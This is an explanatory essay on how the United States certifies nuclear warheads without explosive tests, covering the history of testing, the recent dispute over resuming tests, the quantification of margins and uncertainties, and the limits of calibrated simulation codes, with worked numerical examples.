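# Weapons design without full-scale testing: from nuclear stockpile stewardship to AI

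## What does a full-scale weapons test tell its owner, and what does it tell everyone else?

A full-scale weapons test is a trial of a complete weapon, or of a faithful stand-in, under conditions close to real use. Armed forces have seldom fielded a bomb or missile without such a test. The United States stopped exploding nuclear warheads in tests in 1992, and its laboratories have since vouched for the arsenal with archived test data, small experiments and computer simulation, a programme called stockpile stewardship. Tests are hard to hide, and intelligence services have learned of many weapons programmes by watching for them. It therefore matters to more people than weapon designers whether other states could skip tests in the same way, for other weapons too, and whether artificial intelligence makes that easier.

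A test therefore has two audiences. The owner runs it, in the first place, to find the faults nobody thought of. A calculation contains only the effects that its authors put in, while a test runs the whole device with every effect present. A success also counts as evidence that the weapon is reliable, and it settles an argument inside government, because officers who must build a war plan around a weapon want to have seen it work before they accept it. Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016), in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, likened the Nevada explosions to "final exams" for the scientists as much as for the warheads. (Reis chaired the team that devised the replacement for those exams, so the article is an insider's account.)

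There were too few tests to establish high reliability by statistics alone. According to the same article, the United States built about 70,000 warheads of more than 70 types and conducted just over 1,000 test explosions, or about fifteen per type. Even if all fifteen tests of a type had been identical and successful, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In fact the tests were not identical, because the laboratories kept trying new ideas and instruments.

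Full-scale tests gave designers results they could use to calibrate their models. Webster (2012) explains in *Stockpile Stewardship at Los Alamos* that, in the testing era, the laboratory adjusted its modelling tools until they matched test results. The tools could then predict how similar weapons would behave, but a different type of weapon, or different conditions, required more tests. Webster, who oversaw weapons physics at Los Alamos at the time of writing, names two other sources of confidence that no longer exist: the stockpile was very large, and new warheads replaced old ones after ten to fifteen years, before ageing could matter.

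Engineers distrust calculations alone because of how a modern two-stage warhead works. In the first stage, called the primary, chemical explosives compress plutonium until it undergoes a runaway chain reaction. A surrounding case contains the x-rays this releases, and they set off the second stage, which adds energy from nuclear fusion. Each step depends on the output of the one before, so an early error can grow. The whole sequence also occurs at temperatures and pressures that no laboratory reproduces at full scale.

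Laser fusion, a related and largely unclassified problem, shows how calculation can mislead. The National Ignition Facility in California fires lasers at small capsules of fuel to start fusion. When it was designed, the best codes predicted that the fuel would ignite at that scale. Reis and colleagues reported that the fuel had still not ignited by 2016, and that researchers using better instruments and three-dimensional simulations had traced much of the trouble to small asymmetries and flaws. A plastic support film 110 nanometres thick was enough to disturb a capsule's implosion. The facility achieved ignition in December 2022, thirteen years after it opened.

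Outsiders learn about a test from the traces they can detect, such as ground shaking, radio signals, escaped gas, or new roads and instrument huts in satellite photographs. Any such trace is a test signature. Sometimes the owner wants outsiders to notice. In October 2025 Russia announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo without waiting for anyone to detect them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that if nuclear explosions resumed, leaders would correctly believe that their rivals meant to intimidate them. Some advocates of testing in the United States have also wanted to influence other countries rather than solve an engineering problem. When US officials discussed a nuclear explosion in May 2020, some advocates thought it would help in arms talks with Russia and China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*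 (2025).

### Four kinds of test

A full-scale nuclear test lets its owner measure the complete warhead's performance, above all its yield (the energy it releases). Outsiders can look for seismic waves, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic signals and leaked radioactive gas.

A hydrodynamic test measures how a mock-up of the primary implodes. Explosives compress a substitute for the plutonium while flash x-ray machines and other instruments record how the material moves. The test involves no nuclear reaction, so an outsider may see little beyond the firing site or the building around it.

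A missile flight test shows whether the engines, guidance and re-entry vehicle work together, and the missile radios much of the data to the ground as telemetry. Other countries can intercept that signal, detect the heat of the launch by satellite and track the flight by radar.

A field trial tests a chemical or biological weapon in the open air to measure how the agent (the substance that does the harm) behaves in real weather and over real terrain. Outsiders can mainly observe the test range, which satellites can photograph, and occasionally sick people or dead animals downwind.

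The subcritical experiment falls between the first two. It uses explosives and real plutonium but never reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had carried out 34 of these by May 2024, all since it stopped exploding warheads. They cause much confusion when politicians speak of "nuclear testing".

### From 1,054 explosions to none

By its own count, the United States set off 1,054 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1992, 928 of them in Nevada. Webster counts 194 before the 1958 moratorium and 860 after testing resumed in 1961. The United States learned far more from the later tests. Early tests produced fireball photographs, seismic records, some radiochemistry and a history of the reaction. In later tests, crews lowered the device and a rack of instruments down a shaft, filled the hole, and drilled back after the explosion for debris samples. The laboratories still reanalyse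 those records for the yearly assessment of the arsenal.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, so outsiders could no longer watch the explosions. In *Member Day Testimony Before the House Armed Services Committee*, Titus (2026) reminded Congress that people enjoying themselves in Las Vegas in the 1950s often had a mushroom cloud on the horizon.

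The current pause in US nuclear testing began with a nine-month moratorium under the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell Amendment, which Congress passed and President George H. W. Bush signed in 1992. The amendment also barred underground tests after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since, so the statute no longer prohibits US tests, and the moratorium continues as a policy that successive presidents have renewed.

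President Clinton extended the pause in nuclear testing in July 1993. He asked the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, to remain able to test and to find other ways to maintain confidence in the warheads. A directive that year set the policy for stockpile stewardship, which now assesses each design mainly by comparing its safety margin with the uncertainty in that margin. Planners expected the program to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for a decade, about as much as testing had cost.

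In August 1995, after receiving assurances from the laboratory directors, Clinton backed a treaty that would permit no nuclear yield. The UN General Assembly endorsed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, and Clinton signed it two weeks later. Its first article, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". US officials read this as a ban on anything that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, which leaves subcritical experiments lawful. But according to a National Academies study cited by the Congressional Research Service, Russia and China may regard some experiments with a very small yield as permissible.

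The treaty has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023. Nearly every other state supports the treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in September 2026.

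The American gap dates from 13 October 1999, when the Senate voted 48 to 51 on the treaty, short of the two-thirds it needed. Opponents said that other countries would cheat undetected and that the ban would hamper modernisation of the US arsenal. They also doubted stewardship. Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, who had all held high national-security posts, wrote to the Senate that nobody had made the scientific case that the stockpile could be kept sound over the long term without explosions, and that the new programme was too immature to judge. Reis and colleagues grant that this scepticism was arguably justified at the time.

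Signatories are not free to test before the CTBT enters into force. In September 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council declared that a nuclear test would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, treats that declaration as public recognition of a duty that already binds every signatory. But until the treaty is in force, no state has the right to demand a short-notice inspection of the site of a suspicious event.

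### The instruction to test "on an equal basis"

In late October 2025, shortly before meeting China's leader Xi Jinping, President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the "Department of War", his administration's name for the Department of Defense, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because other countries had testing programmes. He said the process would begin immediately. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Order to ‘Start’ Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*, noted that many people took this to mean explosions, though Trump had not specified the kind of test.

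The order was hard to interpret because the Department of Energy tests warheads, while the Pentagon regularly tests missiles and other delivery systems. The trials Russia had announced just beforehand were also of delivery systems. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) went through the possible readings and could not settle on one. Vice President Vance spoke of making sure that the arsenal functions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "resuming testing" together with the Department of Energy. In a CBS interview, Trump repeated the owner's oldest argument for testing, that without a test "you don't really know how they're gonna work".

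On 2 November Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave a much narrower account, saying the tests would exercise the rest of the weapon without a nuclear explosion (Madhani, 2025, *Trump’s nuclear weapons tests will involve ‘noncritical explosions,’ not atomic blasts*). His department was already doing such work.

The State Department then offered a broader reading of "equal basis". Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno addressed the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026, the day after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals. According to DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, the phrase referred to Russian and Chinese tests that had produced a nuclear yield, including an alleged Chinese explosion in June 2020. Beijing calls that charge groundless. Later that month Assistant Secretary Christopher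 Yeaw said, in remarks carried by SpaceWar, that the United States would return to testing, though not to multi-megaton blasts in the atmosphere, and that the standard was whatever China or Russia did. On that reading, an "equal" test would be a small nuclear explosion like those Washington accuses Russia and China of concealing.

The two departments still disagree. In May 2026 the trade publication ExchangeMonitor reported that Wright saw no need for the country to conduct explosive tests. He and Brandon Williams, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's weapons agency, acknowledged that the president could choose to test anyway. In August, Yeaw argued that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations, according to *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026).

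No American nuclear explosion has followed the order. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that there had been none by 24 September 2026, eleven months after the order, and no report of a test has appeared since, up to early December. NNSA set off a large underground blast in Nevada on 30 September, but it used chemical explosives, to improve its detection of other countries' nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in September that he believed the White House was still exploring its options, and on 9 October he still described resumed testing as a threat (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026). The administration has meanwhile pressed China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, as Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in October in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*.

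If the president ordered a test, the wait would depend on its purpose. The official goal is to be ready within 24 to 36 months, but ExchangeMonitor (2025) estimated six to ten months for a "simple" test. Environmental and safety rules cause more of the delay than engineering does, and a president can waive them by declaring a national emergency. But the owner learns little from an explosion measured with few instruments, so a hurried test would serve mainly as a message to foreign governments. President Putin has already promised to respond with a Russian test.

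Some American weapon scientists sincerely believe that the arsenal will need explosive tests to stay reliable in the long run, whatever other countries do, according to Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment in an Associated Press story that WTOP ran in February 2026. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues against resuming tests because the United States has more test data and better computers than its rivals, and a general resumption would let them catch up. Russia has conducted 715 tests and China 45, by the Carnegie Endowment's figures. Chinese designers have far less test data to check their models against than the Americans do, so each new test would be worth more to them.

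## How does the United States certify a nuclear warhead without exploding it?

The directors of the American weapons laboratories certify a warhead by formally declaring that it meets the military's requirements, including that it can survive the conditions between storage and target. Goodwin and Juzaitis (2006), in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, treat that declaration as the last step in a long process of checking. Both were senior managers, one at Lawrence Livermore and the other at Los Alamos, which design the nuclear parts of American warheads. A third laboratory, Sandia, is responsible for most of the other parts, including those for arming and firing. Once a design is in service, the laboratories reassess it every year to see whether the declaration still holds.

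Even when the laboratories could carry out test explosions, these were only part of the basis for certification. Miller (2025) goes further in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, writing that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests". He explains that very few stockpiled weapons were tested in a form close to how the military would use them, and that there were too few tests to cover the full range of conditions. Designers filled the gaps with calculation and judgement.

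Miller, a former director of Livermore, helped to set up stewardship, so he is defending his own work. He was answering Mark Schneider, who had argued in a think-tank paper two months earlier that stewardship usually amounts to putting a new aircraft into service without flight-testing it. Miller replies that the refurbished warheads are no more new than a refurbished 1980s Chevrolet. His comparison fits a warhead better than Schneider's if the warhead has hardly changed since its designers tested it, but it weakens as changes accumulate. Senior NNSA officials had already told Congress's auditors that they expected small changes over a warhead's long life to make its performance less and less certain, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006).

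### Taking old warheads apart

The yearly work starts with surveillance, in which crews withdraw sample warheads from the stockpile, dismantle them and look for corroded metal, cracked explosive and other signs of change. The Department of Energy (2025) pays for this through a programme that also maintains and assesses every weapon type until it is scrapped. Some faults come with age, while others have been there since the weapon was designed or built. Goodwin and Juzaitis called the latter "birth defects" and warned that history suggests a major surprise every few years.

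In 2006 many warheads were close to 30 years old, although their designers had generally planned for about 20. GAO noted that warheads do not always age gradually. Replacing a worn part is also difficult, because workers had essentially made each weapon by hand and the plants had since dismantled some of the production lines. In the 1990s some people thought the country could avoid most of the scientific work by rebuilding each warhead exactly as before. That idea lost support as people realised that the factories could no longer follow the old specifications, partly for environmental reasons.

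Plutonium worries the laboratories most, because its own radioactivity slowly damages it. The pit, the plutonium core of a warhead's primary, is also difficult to replace. The official goal is to make at least 80 pits a year. By September 2024 Los Alamos had made more than 40 development pits, but NNSA still had to qualify the manufacturing process for the next warhead. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the government, reviewed how the evidence on aging has changed in *Plutonium Aging* (2026). Before 2010, tests on plutonium as old as the stockpile's showed no loss of the properties that matter to a weapon, in part because the metal partly repairs its own radiation damage. After 2010 some effects of age began to appear. NNSA responded in 2021 with a ten-year research plan, and the first five years of results show gradual changes too small to raise doubts about present performance.

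### Experiments on pieces of the problem

If a material has changed, the laboratories must measure whether the change matters. JASPER, a gas gun in Nevada, fires projectiles at small plutonium targets to measure how the metal responds to a shock. It had fired 193 shots in just over twenty years, according to NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024). The laboratories can test aged explosive directly. For other materials, they run scaled-down experiments or compare old samples with new ones.

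Subcritical experiments let the laboratories compare old and new plutonium under the sort of shock it would undergo in a weapon. Neither a gas gun nor a hydrodynamic test on a substitute metal can fully do this. Subcritical experiments have lacked good enough images, but Scorpius, an accelerator under construction in Nevada, should provide them by taking rapid x-rays as the plutonium moves. The project is late, and JASON urged NNSA to begin experiments with the new equipment before fiscal year 2030 if possible and by 2035 at the latest.

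During the 1958–1961 moratorium, the United States conducted tests with very small nuclear explosions, none yielding more energy than four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. Miller judges such tests unreasonably expensive for the data they give, and rates a well-instrumented subcritical experiment more highly. If the explosions that Washington accuses Russia and China of conducting were on that scale, American designers would learn little by copying them.

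Experiments at the National Ignition Facility address the hottest part of a nuclear explosion by producing temperatures and pressures that chemical explosives cannot reach. Miller credits the facility with better models of how materials, including nuclear ones, behave in a nuclear explosion. GAO was more guarded while the facility was under construction, saying that its conditions would approach those in a weapon without equalling them, so scientists would still have to extrapolate.

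The facility also tests the people and the codes, because a team has to predict a difficult result and then compare its prediction with the measurement. A JASON panel wrote in 2005 that the facility would be too busy trying to achieve ignition by 2010 to do much weapons work before then. Ignition came only in 2022. Miller regards the eventual success as evidence that the stewardship approach works on hard physics. It is, but the researchers could keep adjusting the experiment until the fuel ignited, which nobody can do with a warhead. The facility costs about $400 million a year to run, and Schneider argued that the same money would pay for enough nuclear tests to assure the arsenal. Miller answers that testing cost $548 million in 1985, or about $1.65 billion in today's money.

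### Codes, computers and the archive

Each experiment covers one material or one stage, and only a simulation can combine the stages. A simulation code divides a warhead into small cells and calculates, in tiny time steps, how matter and energy move between them. Designers used such codes throughout the testing era, but the computers were slow and the physics was incomplete. Goodwin and Juzaitis acknowledge that designers often calibrated the codes by multiplying parts of the calculation by improvised correction factors.

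In the 1990s the Department of Energy began the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative to replace correction factors with physics. Between 2001 and 2005 NNSA spent about $7.6 billion, in 2005 dollars, on six scientific programmes. Computing was the largest, at $3.7 billion, followed by laser fusion at $2.6 billion, while the programme that studied the primary as a whole received $266 million. The latest result is El Capitan at Livermore, NNSA's first "exascale" machine, which means it can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. NNSA described it in 2024 as the world's fastest supercomputer. Miller estimates that supercomputers have become ten million times more capable in thirty years.

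Some of that speed goes into smaller cells, three dimensions instead of two, and physics that older machines could not include. Much of the rest goes into running the code many times with slightly different values for an uncertain property of a metal, for example, so that a laboratory can see how much that uncertainty could affect the result.

The codes behind these calculations have to reproduce what instruments recorded during past explosions in Nevada. In 2009 the laboratories still used four adjustable parameters, known as "knobs", to make the codes fit the data. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a review that Congress had requested, called the knobs the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion.

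A code with enough knobs can match a test for the wrong reason. In one case that lasted for decades, Livermore's first two-dimensional codes, from the 1960s, gave results that seemed to violate conservation of energy when designers compared them with real tests. The designers could tolerate the discrepancy while they had new explosions to calibrate against. After 1992 they had to find the cause, and Miller counts the solution, which is still classified, among the programme's best results.

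He also reports that during the testing era, designers often needed different settings for different tests within one family of weapons. Today they check a simulation against all the tests of a broad category at once, often without significant changes to the settings. This is much better evidence than a match to one test, because a wrong model is less likely to fit many different results with the same settings. But it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because the programmers have known the test results since 1992. The laboratories also cannot yet describe the entire test archive with a single approach.

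The archive of past nuclear tests also has gaps. Most tests measured overall quantities such as yield, and few were designed to resolve a specific uncertain process inside the device. More computing power often cannot make up for the missing measurements.

### Margins and uncertainties

By the late 1990s the laboratories had done plenty of research but had no agreed way to use it to judge whether a warhead would work. Many outsiders regarded the research as a "giant sandbox", according to *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), the JASON panel's review of the method that the laboratories then adopted. Livermore and Los Alamos began to develop QMU in 2001. Its central idea comes from ordinary engineering, where a part is safe if its margin before failure is larger than the plausible error in the engineers' estimates.

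The unit of analysis is the performance gate, a range of values that some quantity must fall within for the next stage to work. Eardley and colleagues explain it with a petrol engine. The spark in a cylinder needs a certain minimum energy to light the fuel. Above that minimum, extra energy makes almost no difference to the cylinder's output. Just below it, the cylinder produces nothing, so a graph of output against spark energy has a cliff at the minimum.

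The laboratories could not simply use textbook error analysis because of the cliff. That method estimates the effect of a small input error by multiplying the error by the slope of the output. It works where the output changes smoothly, but it fails near a cliff, where the slope changes suddenly. There, engineers need to know how far they are from the edge.

The margin, M, is the distance between the best estimate of a quantity and the minimum needed to pass the gate. The uncertainty, U, combines the possible errors in the estimate and in the minimum. If U covers every error that could reasonably occur, any ratio M/U above 1 means that the weapon should pass. The laboratories want M/U to be well above 1 because nobody can be sure that U covers every such error.

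An example in arbitrary units shows how much depends on U. Suppose the best estimate is 100 and the minimum is 80, so that M = 20. Two sources of doubt contribute errors of 6 and 8. If they are independent, they will seldom both be at their worst in the same direction, and statisticians combine them "in quadrature", by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the root:

U = √(6² + 8²) = √100 = 10, so M/U = 20/10 = 2.

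If both errors have the same underlying cause, they rise together, and the analyst should add them. A cautious analyst may add them even without knowing of such a cause. This gives U = 6 + 8 = 14, and M/U falls to 1.43. If a colleague instead finds a third independent source of uncertainty, worth 12, combining all three in quadrature gives U = √244, or about 15.6, and M/U falls to 1.28.

| Doubts on the list | Combined in quadrature | Added linearly |
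| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 and 8 | U = 10, M/U = 2.00 | U = 14, M/U = 1.43 |
| 6, 8 and 12 | U = 15.6, M/U = 1.28 | U = 26, M/U = 0.77 |

The weapon is identical in all four cases, but with three doubts on the list it passes under one rule and fails under the other. A team that missed the third doubt would have reported a comfortable ratio of 2. A large margin protects against this kind of mistake. If M had been 100, the ratio would have been 3.8 even in the worst case in the table.

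Turning the ratio into a probability requires further assumptions. If the errors follow a bell curve and U is one standard deviation, a ratio of 2 leaves about a 2.3 per cent chance that the true value lies below the minimum, and a ratio of 1.28 leaves about a 10 per cent chance. If U is two standard deviations, a ratio of 2 leaves about a 3 in 100,000 chance. The National Research Council found in 2009 that the laboratories had no common rule on whether U meant one standard deviation or two.

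The chance of falling short also depends on the shape of the curve. Eardley and colleagues warn about distributions with long tails, where large errors are rare but still too likely to ignore. If the curve is a Lorentzian, a standard long-tailed distribution, with a half-width of 10, the chance of falling short in the first example is about 15 per cent. The definition of M also varies. Eardley and colleagues subtract U from the margin before forming the ratio, which would turn the example's 2 into a 1. Anyone comparing ratios from two reports needs to check the definitions first.

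The same probability can also describe different kinds of doubt. The National Research Council imagined two stockpiles in which each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of working. In the first, loose manufacturing makes one warhead in ten a dud, so assigning two warheads to a target gives a 99 per cent chance that at least one works. In the second, the warheads are practically identical and the scientists are 90 per cent sure of the physics, so either all of them work or none does, and assigning a second warhead leaves the chance at 90 per cent. Most of the doubt about the physics of an untested change is shared across warheads in this way, so building more of them does not reduce it.

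### What the reviewers found

Eardley and colleagues called QMU "highly promising" but "unfinished". For most of the failure modes the laboratories showed them, M/U was between 2 and 10. One component of one weapon had an unsatisfactory ratio, so its designers made a change that would greatly raise the ratio while slightly compromising another part. QMU had helped the laboratory find the weapon's weakest spot, which was what managers there most wanted from the method.

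The panel's main demand was a complete list of gates and failure modes, compiled the same way for every weapon. It also found that people in the programme disagreed about what QMU was. Some designers saw it as statistics, while others feared it would push expert judgement aside. The panel itself doubted that statistics could be central, because the test record was too small and uneven. It also thought that gates could not always be treated separately, since how a weapon gets through one may affect the next.

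The founding paper required margins to exceed uncertainties "significantly" but did not define the word. GAO found that Livermore and Los Alamos calculated and combined uncertainties differently, and Livermore officials said their way of combining them had limited scientific support. Livermore was willing to calculate a single ratio for an important failure mode, but Los Alamos preferred not to, partly because the Pentagon might think the method was more formal than it was. Sandia said that it had its own version and that the other two laboratories had left it out.

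GAO criticized NNSA's management of QMU more than the science. NNSA had stated that QMU was 10 per cent complete at the end of 2004, but its officials could not show GAO how they had measured that. One plan called for completion by 2010 and another by 2014. NNSA agreed that it needed to manage the work better but objected that the laboratories were already using QMU effectively and that GAO had given it too little credit.

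An NNSA advisory council reported in 2004 that it had seen no method, even in principle, for calculating a single probability that a whole warhead would work. The laboratories replied that they did not attempt this, and aimed only to show that each critical factor had more margin than uncertainty. That is a more modest claim than a reliability figure, because ten independent gates, each with a 97.7 per cent chance of success, would all succeed only 79 per cent of the time.

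In 2009 the National Research Council called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) "a sound and valuable framework". It thought it useful for the laboratories to try different methods, but harmful for them to use the same words for different things. Its harshest criticism was of how they estimated uncertainty. The laboratories mostly calculated how the code's output changed when they varied the inputs, and did not separately estimate the errors caused by oversized simulation cells or by crude models of processes smaller than a cell. Those errors became part of the overall mismatch between simulation and test, where a designer could easily attribute them to the wrong cause. The council also noticed an unstated assumption that an imperfect code can still reliably calculate how sensitive a weapon is to change. It asked for written guidance, common definitions, and an annual review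 that reports a margin and uncertainty for every critical gate.

Miller later reports that the laboratories have explained many old test anomalies and removed significant correction factors, and that designers take every opportunity to increase margins. He does not say whether the laboratories now share one definition of U. Some of the gaps are closing slowly, including those on plutonium ageing. In 2005 Eardley and colleagues listed a database of ageing effects among the tasks to complete within about a year. In 2026 JASON judged the laboratories on track to update each weapon's margins and uncertainties according to pit age by fiscal year 2030. It also called some statistical analyses of old data "difficult, and risky" when the original tests had a different purpose, and it wanted rigorous outside review before anyone relied on those analyses.

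### Judgement, rivals and a yearly letter

People still decide whether to certify a warhead, and experts choose what goes on the "watch list" of possible failures, where to set each threshold and how wide each uncertainty should be. The National Research Council concluded that nobody could reduce QMU to "a black box of mathematical formulas", and that it would depend on experienced weapon designers for the foreseeable future.

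Eardley and colleagues proposed measuring how often such experts are wrong by counting the test explosions that had surprised their planners, either by missing the expected yield or by producing a yield when nobody expected one. From informal conversations at the laboratories, they guessed that this had happened in 24 of nearly 1,200 tests, or 2 per cent. The official total is 1,054 tests, which hardly changes the result. They had not gone through the records, and suggested that an independent historian should do so and publish the answer. They thought 2 per cent was acceptable, and probably an overestimate for today's warheads, which have had more testing and analysis than earlier ones. Unlike today's experts, however, the experts behind that record could compare their predictions with a new explosion every few weeks, on average.

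The laboratories try to make up for this by having separate teams challenge their assessments. Under the U.S. Code's *Chapter 602*, each laboratory director must appoint a "red team" that includes experts from both of the other laboratories, and the team must challenge the assessment. NNSA may also set up teams from the rival design laboratory, with full access to the test data, to do their own calculations and experiments. In *Developing the Annual Assessment*, Wallace (2018), then director of Los Alamos, describes a summer of briefings by his own weapon managers, the red team, and Livermore staff who had independently assessed the Los Alamos weapons. At Sandia, three independent teams check the work, according to Sandia Lab News (2025).

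Each year's assessment begins in the archive. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* describes tens of millions of records, many of which exist nowhere else. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories and the head of Strategic Command, which is in charge of the nuclear forces, then each report on the weapons they are responsible for. The law gives them until 1 December, though Los Alamos usually signs its letter in September. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense must send the reports to the President by 1 February. They may add comments but may not change the reports, which are classified. The President must send everything to Congress by 15 March.

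By law, every report must say whether an underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve any problem with these weapons. An official who thinks a test is necessary must specify it and explain why nothing else would do. The report must also address tests that would be useful but not necessary, so a director can express interest in testing without declaring the stockpile in trouble. Miller wrote in November 2025 that the assessments continued to find no technical need for a test. In March 2026, officials were still working out how to carry out President Trump's order to test. Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reports that the admiral in command of US nuclear forces told senators that month that he supported the latest such finding.

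Schneider distrusts this procedure, calling it "quasi-political" and arguing that the laboratories have acquired a vested interest in stewardship. They do receive billions of dollars for the programme they judge, and most of the reviewers work for one of the three laboratories. But the designers at Livermore and Los Alamos are rivals who gain prestige by finding each other's mistakes, and Strategic Command takes advice from a separate panel. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because asking for a test would be unlikely to shrink a laboratory's budget. Outsiders cannot determine whether the assessments are biased while the reports remain secret.

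Miller considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories, ahead of any shortage of computers or experiments. He doubts that a few demonstration explosions would reduce it, because they would probably work and make everyone even more confident. He recommends a thorough outside review with access to all the classified data, and says the last one was in 1999.

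## How far from tested designs can the simulations be trusted?

Ageing, replacement parts and new designs all make the arsenal less like the devices its designers tested in Nevada. How far the simulation codes can be trusted as these differences grow depends on how much of their accuracy comes from correct physics and how much from adjustment to old test results.

### Calibration is not prediction

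Designers calibrate a simulation by adjusting it until it reproduces existing measurements, and validate it by checking it against measurements that nobody used in the adjustment. With enough adjustable parameters, they can calibrate a code even if its physics is wrong. Such a code will probably fail validation, but only if the validation measurements differ enough from those used in calibration.

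In 2013 a National Academies committee examined the laboratories' main weapons codes. The developers acknowledged that they could not yet reliably predict several key processes, including how energy flows through the device, without calibrating the code to experiments for each problem.

Ten years later, the simulations had improved less than the growth in computing power might suggest. According to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), no calculation could yet resolve every relevant length and time scale, and the tools that had been essential in designing the present stockpile still relied heavily on data from underground tests. The committee described the resulting methods as "not predictive outside the range of the data in which they were calibrated". A change in design, manufacturing or even a weapon's age might make them invalid.

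The committee used chemical explosive as its main illustration because much of the physics is unclassified. Around 2001, a researcher simulated about a cubic millimetre of explosive, grain by grain. The simulation used roughly a billion cells, but it left out friction between the grains and modelled the burning crudely. The committee concluded that even an exascale computer, such as El Capitan, could not predict the behaviour of explosives from first principles, and that much the same was true of the later stages of a weapon. Designers therefore simulate whole weapons using simplified models fitted to experiments and to more detailed simulations.

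Miller is more optimistic, writing that the same settings now often fit a whole category of old tests. The two accounts are compatible, because the committee's harshest criticism is of the older tools and Miller is describing the newest. He too sets a limit, writing that stewardship works as long as changes to a warhead are "well grounded in the past nuclear test data base" and leave enough margin.

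### Two curves through three tests

A toy example with invented numbers shows why that limit matters. Suppose a device's output, y, depends on one design feature, x. Engineers have tested it at x = 1, 2 and 3 and measured outputs of 10, 20 and 30. Model A is a straight line:

y = 10x

Model B has an extra term:

y = 10x − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The extra term is zero at x = 1, 2 and 3, so both models match every test perfectly.

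| Design | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x = 1, 2, 3 (tested) | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20, 30 |
| x = 2.5 (between tests) | 25 | 25.4 |
| x = 4 (just outside) | 40 | 34 |
| x = 5 (well outside) | 50 | 26 |

Which model is right matters little between the tested points but a great deal at x = 5. If the device needs an output of 40 to work, it exceeds that by 10 under Model A and falls short by 14 under Model B.

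Ordinary error analysis would not reveal the danger. Suppose each measurement has a standard error of 1. An engineer who fits a straight line by least squares will predict an output of 50 at x = 5, with a standard error of √(1/3 + 9/2), or about 2.2. If U is two standard errors, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 10/4.4, or about 2.3, which looks adequate. But that uncertainty includes only the error in fitting the line, not the possibility that the relationship isn't linear.

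Holding back one test result to check the fit does not help either. An engineer who fits a line to the first two results will predict the third exactly, but will still be badly wrong at x = 5 if Model B is true. A new test at x = 4 would show which model is right. Without one, the engineer must know enough physics to rule out one of the models. The laboratories' small experiments are meant to provide that knowledge.

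Real codes have the same weakness. Laboratory staff showed the 2013 National Academies committee a study of an implosion in which they had varied a model's parameters, replaced one model with another, and changed numerical choices such as cell size. All three significantly affected the result. Varying the parameters had the smallest effect, but the laboratories' uncertainty estimates relied mainly on that method.

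The same committee heard that the code's results became less accurate when staff replaced an old equation of state (a description of how a material's density and energy change with pressure and temperature) with a more modern one. The staff went back to the new version with fresh data and expected to improve it. The committee rightly saw this as science working as it should. But the staff caught the error because they had measurements to compare with, and there may be none for an untested design.

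### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The United States nearly tried this with a new design. In the mid-2000s Congress funded work on a Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was supposed to be easier to manufacture than the Cold War models and to have larger margins, so that the country would be less likely to need test explosions. Cold War designers had sought the highest possible yield from small, light missile warheads, which left thin margins. The new programme relaxed that demand considerably to add margin. In 2007 NNSA chose a Livermore design, known as WR-1.

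Congress wanted to know whether QMU, the comparison of margins with uncertainties, could support such a warhead without nuclear tests. The National Research Council, then the research arm of the National Academies, reviewed the question in 2009 and gave a qualified yes in *QMU and the RRW Program*. The laboratories could in principle certify a new design without testing it if it was close enough to designs that had already worked. They would have to show that it rested on well-understood principles, that it resembled successful designs in the ways that mattered, and that experiments had filled any gaps. The review committee wanted critical margins of at least about three times the uncertainty, and a more mature version of QMU than the laboratories then had. It also strongly preferred interpolation to extrapolation, which in the toy example means a design at 2.5 rather than one at 5.

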